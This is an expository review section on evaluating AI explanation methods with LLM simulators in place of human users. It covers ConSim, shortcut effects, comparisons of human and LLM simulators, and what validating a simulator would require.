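| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation method significantly improved on the score alone for the simulators or the analysts. Martin and colleagues regard this match as initial evidence for SimEvals, but it is weak evidence because a simulator that ignored the explanations would also have shown no difference. To check that the simulators weren't just copying the fraud score, they showed that the simulators lost less revenue than the fraud model. But the simulator without explanations also lost less revenue than the fraud model, so the improvement may have come from the transaction's features. Guo and colleagues' proof implies that a simulator with enough training data would gain nothing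 from these explanations, which makes the null result even less informative.

On individual transactions, the simulators predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's score did. The simulators lost the least revenue with TreeInterpreter, while the analysts lost the least with no explanation, but neither difference was significant. Martin and colleagues say that SimEvals can't replace a user study. Because the analysts and simulators were both looking for fraud, the comparison bears more on premise 5, about real tasks, than on anyone's ability to predict the fraud model.

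### Simulators that read a prompt

A large language model can learn from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used LLM simulators to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. To make one, researchers break down a classifier's internal activity into directions called concepts. They label each concept with the words that activate it most and calculate how much it counts towards each class. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession, a concept labelled "Dentistry, teeth" might count towards "dentist".

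The simulator first gets a description of the task, sometimes with the main concepts for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output, and predicts the outputs for 20 more. The classifier misclassified about half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score about 50%.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared several ways of choosing the concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation did best, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, while two older methods, PCA and SVD, did worse than no explanation at all. Two Gemini models gave almost the same ranking. Methods that scored lower on computed measures of complexity also tended to do better. This shows that sparsity tracks what helps an LLM simulator, but not that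 it is a good proxy for what helps people.

Poché and colleagues found that explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained the real class names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, so they replaced the names, changing "surgeon" to "Class_0", for example. Explanations then produced a clear gain.

*ConSim* cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) as evidence that language models can stand in for people. That paper repeated one user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with language models as the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the results depended on which model was used and whether it could remember its earlier answers. A single study of other kinds of explanation gives little reason to trust a language model's ranking of concept methods, and *ConSim* acknowledges that there is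 no actual proof that people would produce a similar ranking.

### Two ways to score well without the explanation

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, a team overlapping with the earlier one, tested the method again in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using different classifiers and a newer simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The ranking was broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of matrix factorisation above the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD near the bottom. They then added feature attributions, written rationales and three more simulators, and used six data sets in all.

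The gains from explanations were small. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi as simulators, average scores stayed at about 64% to 68% whatever the prompt contained. Concept explanations generally added only one to three points. Attributions brought a significant gain only with Qwen, and rationales did not bring one with any of the three. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest simulator.

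A prompt with only the task description and the class names was enough for scores above 70% on several data sets. If the simulator matches a share $a$ of the classifier's correct outputs and a share $e$ of its mistakes, its score on the balanced texts is

$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,e$$

Even with $a = 1$, a score of 0.7 requires $e$ to be at least 0.4. The simulator therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs, presumably because some texts mislead both models.

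On IMDB film reviews, the simulators gave the true label over 90% of the time with this prompt, but agreed with the classifier on only about half of the reviews, as they did with every other prompt. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Across all the data sets, a simulator gave the same answers under any two prompts 77% to 90% of the time on average. The quality of the concepts also made little difference. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder and SVD both scored 71.2%, although the autoencoder's leading concept for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while SVD's was about professors and scholarship and counted against the class.

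Poché and colleagues explain these results with the shortcut hypothesis, which is that the simulator relies mostly on its prior knowledge of the task and explanations change its answers only a little. The clearest gains came on a data set with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where that prior knowledge was less useful. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when its own answer differed didn't solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

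This shortcut makes a high score poor evidence for an explanation. It doesn't show that LLM simulators differ from people, because people can take it too, as respondents in the animal survey could.

Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues devised a deliberately empty explanation that uses the class names as the concepts. With the real names visible, it attributed the classifier's choice of "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon", and scored almost the same as no explanation. When the names were hidden, it linked Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator could classify the texts itself and translate its answer into "Class_0".

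This empty explanation beat every other concept method on the anonymised test. It scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder's gain was therefore about 11.6 points, all of which may have come from words like "Dentistry" that identify the hidden class. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms would also reveal the classes.

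The researchers recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that a language model can't already solve, and always including a baseline that only reveals the labels. They also recommend running enough repetitions for stable estimates, reporting effect sizes as well as significance tests, and giving separate results for several LLM simulators, preferably good ones. Using good simulators partly conflicts with choosing tasks that a language model can't already solve, since a better model is usually better at solving the task directly. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

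### People and LLM simulators on the same questions

The best recent comparison with people comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, and explained its answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question such as "Do all birds fly?", GPT-4's answer, and a changed version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?". They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version, first without its explanation and then with it.

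The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When LLM simulators did the same task on a larger set of questions, with explanations from three models, accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1.

These gains look much larger partly because the simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. When GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the changed questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.6% of the questions without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, but its overall score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. Nearly 90% of that gain came from answering more often. If it had guessed at random on the questions it declined,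 the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

The simulator's gains and people's gains also came from different questions. In the table, the simulator's gains are for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations only, while people's results combine these with justifications that GPT-4 gave after answering. The agreement columns show how often a simulator and a person gave the same answer when both had explanations.

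| Change to the question | People's gain (points) | GPT-4.1's gain (points) | GPT-3.5 Turbo agrees with people | GPT-4.1 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 writes a new question | −2 | +20.5 | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-4 writes a new question | +1 | +14.9 | 44% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 writes a new question | 0 | +18.0 | 56% | 74% |
| An assumption is reversed | +4 | +18.6 | 30% | 60% |
| Background facts are added | +6 | +1.0 | 82% | 48% |
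| A key term is replaced | +4 | +15.1 | 74% | 48% |
| A word like "all" becomes "some" | +2 | +23.4 | 74% | 52% |

Explanations helped people most when the new question contained added facts, but those were the questions where they helped GPT-4.1 least. GPT-4.1 already gave an answer to 96% of them without an explanation. The order of people's gains across question types may be mostly noise, but these results give no evidence that the simulator can predict where explanations help people.

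Overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as a person 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1's agreement rates, averaged across question types, were about 57% in both cases. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore did not answer more like a person, despite being the more capable model. The rate at which two volunteers agreed with each other also matters, since an LLM simulator can hardly be expected to match people better than they match one another.

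Explanations made people far more confident but barely more accurate. Accuracy scores would also not capture this effect, which was one of the clearest. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail.

### An "established" correlation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from July 2026, uses an automated simulator to estimate how useful highlighted words are to people. It justifies this with an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and human evaluations of usefulness. That sentence comes from *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), which the thesis reprints as a chapter.

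That paper cites *Evaluating Explanations*, the study whose human and automated results differed, for the idea that a trained model can approximate human understanding. Its own test departs from that study's design by including the highlights when the simulator makes its predictions, on the grounds that they contain no information beyond the input. But the choice of words to highlight depends on the model being explained, so it can reveal that model's output.

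For simulatability in general, it cites two works that compared automated simulators with people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges LLM simulators by how well they agree with people. This approach is sensible, but the paper applies it to written explanations, not highlighted words.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) compares automated scores with human ones. The score is meant to separate explanations that help a simulator predict the output from those that simply reveal it. Three of the paper's authors acted as the simulator for 600 cases. Their scores for individual explanations had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the automated scores, so one set of ranks accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher, at 0.53, for whether an explanation revealed the output, but that isn't a measure of usefulness.

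Later papers described the result more generously when they cited it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) refers to a "moderate to high correlation with human scores" among both experts and crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers had only rated the explanations, and in several user studies people's ratings poorly predicted their performance. The only support for the "established" correlation is therefore a modest relation for written explanations, with the researchers themselves as participants, and a human experiment on highlighted words is evidence against it.

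### What would validate a simulator

Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition would allow researchers to rely on an LLM simulator once human experiments had validated it. A validation study should check whether the explanation methods that produce a larger gain $\Delta(E)$ for people also produce a larger gain for the simulator. Agreement on individual answers isn't enough, because if most film reviews are obviously positive or negative, people and the simulator will agree on nearly all of them, even if the explanations that help the simulator do nothing for people. People and the simulator would need the same information and the same answer options, including any option to decline to guess. The methods should include one that is known to be useless, such as naming the class.

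Small gains make this expensive. If people's accuracy is $p$ without explanations, and a study compares separate groups, the number of independent answers it needs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,p\,(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $\delta = 0.03$, this requires nearly 4,000 answers per condition. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 in their whole experiment. Researchers are unlikely to collect enough human answers to check a ranking of concept methods in which neighbours differ by a point or two. It would be more realistic to validate the simulator on methods that differ greatly and treat small differences between its scores as ties.

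A model that matches people's performance with one kind of explanation may not match it with another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared an LLM simulator with a trained student on the same question-answering models. When attributions were written out as standard sentences, the correlation between the two simulators' scores was weaker than for other explanations, or even negative, so methods that helped the LLM often did not help the student. At most one of the two can be tracking people's performance on those explanations. The simulator also needs to be checked again on each new task, because its prior knowledge dominated on film reviews but mattered less on subtle emotions.

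A new simulator is the easiest change to validate, because researchers could keep people's answers from the validation study and run each new language model on the same questions, as long as the answers have not leaked into its training data. They would have to do this for every model, because Llama-3.1-8B reversed the results of the other three simulators in the September 2026 study.

Until someone runs such checks, a simulator is more useful for deciding what to test on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends automated checks of faithfulness before a user study, so that unfaithful explanations don't mislead participants. Researchers could similarly use a simulator to screen out methods before recruiting participants, but only if the methods it screens out rarely help people. Establishing that also requires some human evidence, because a team that had screened its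 explanations with Llama-3.1-8B alone would have had nothing left to test.
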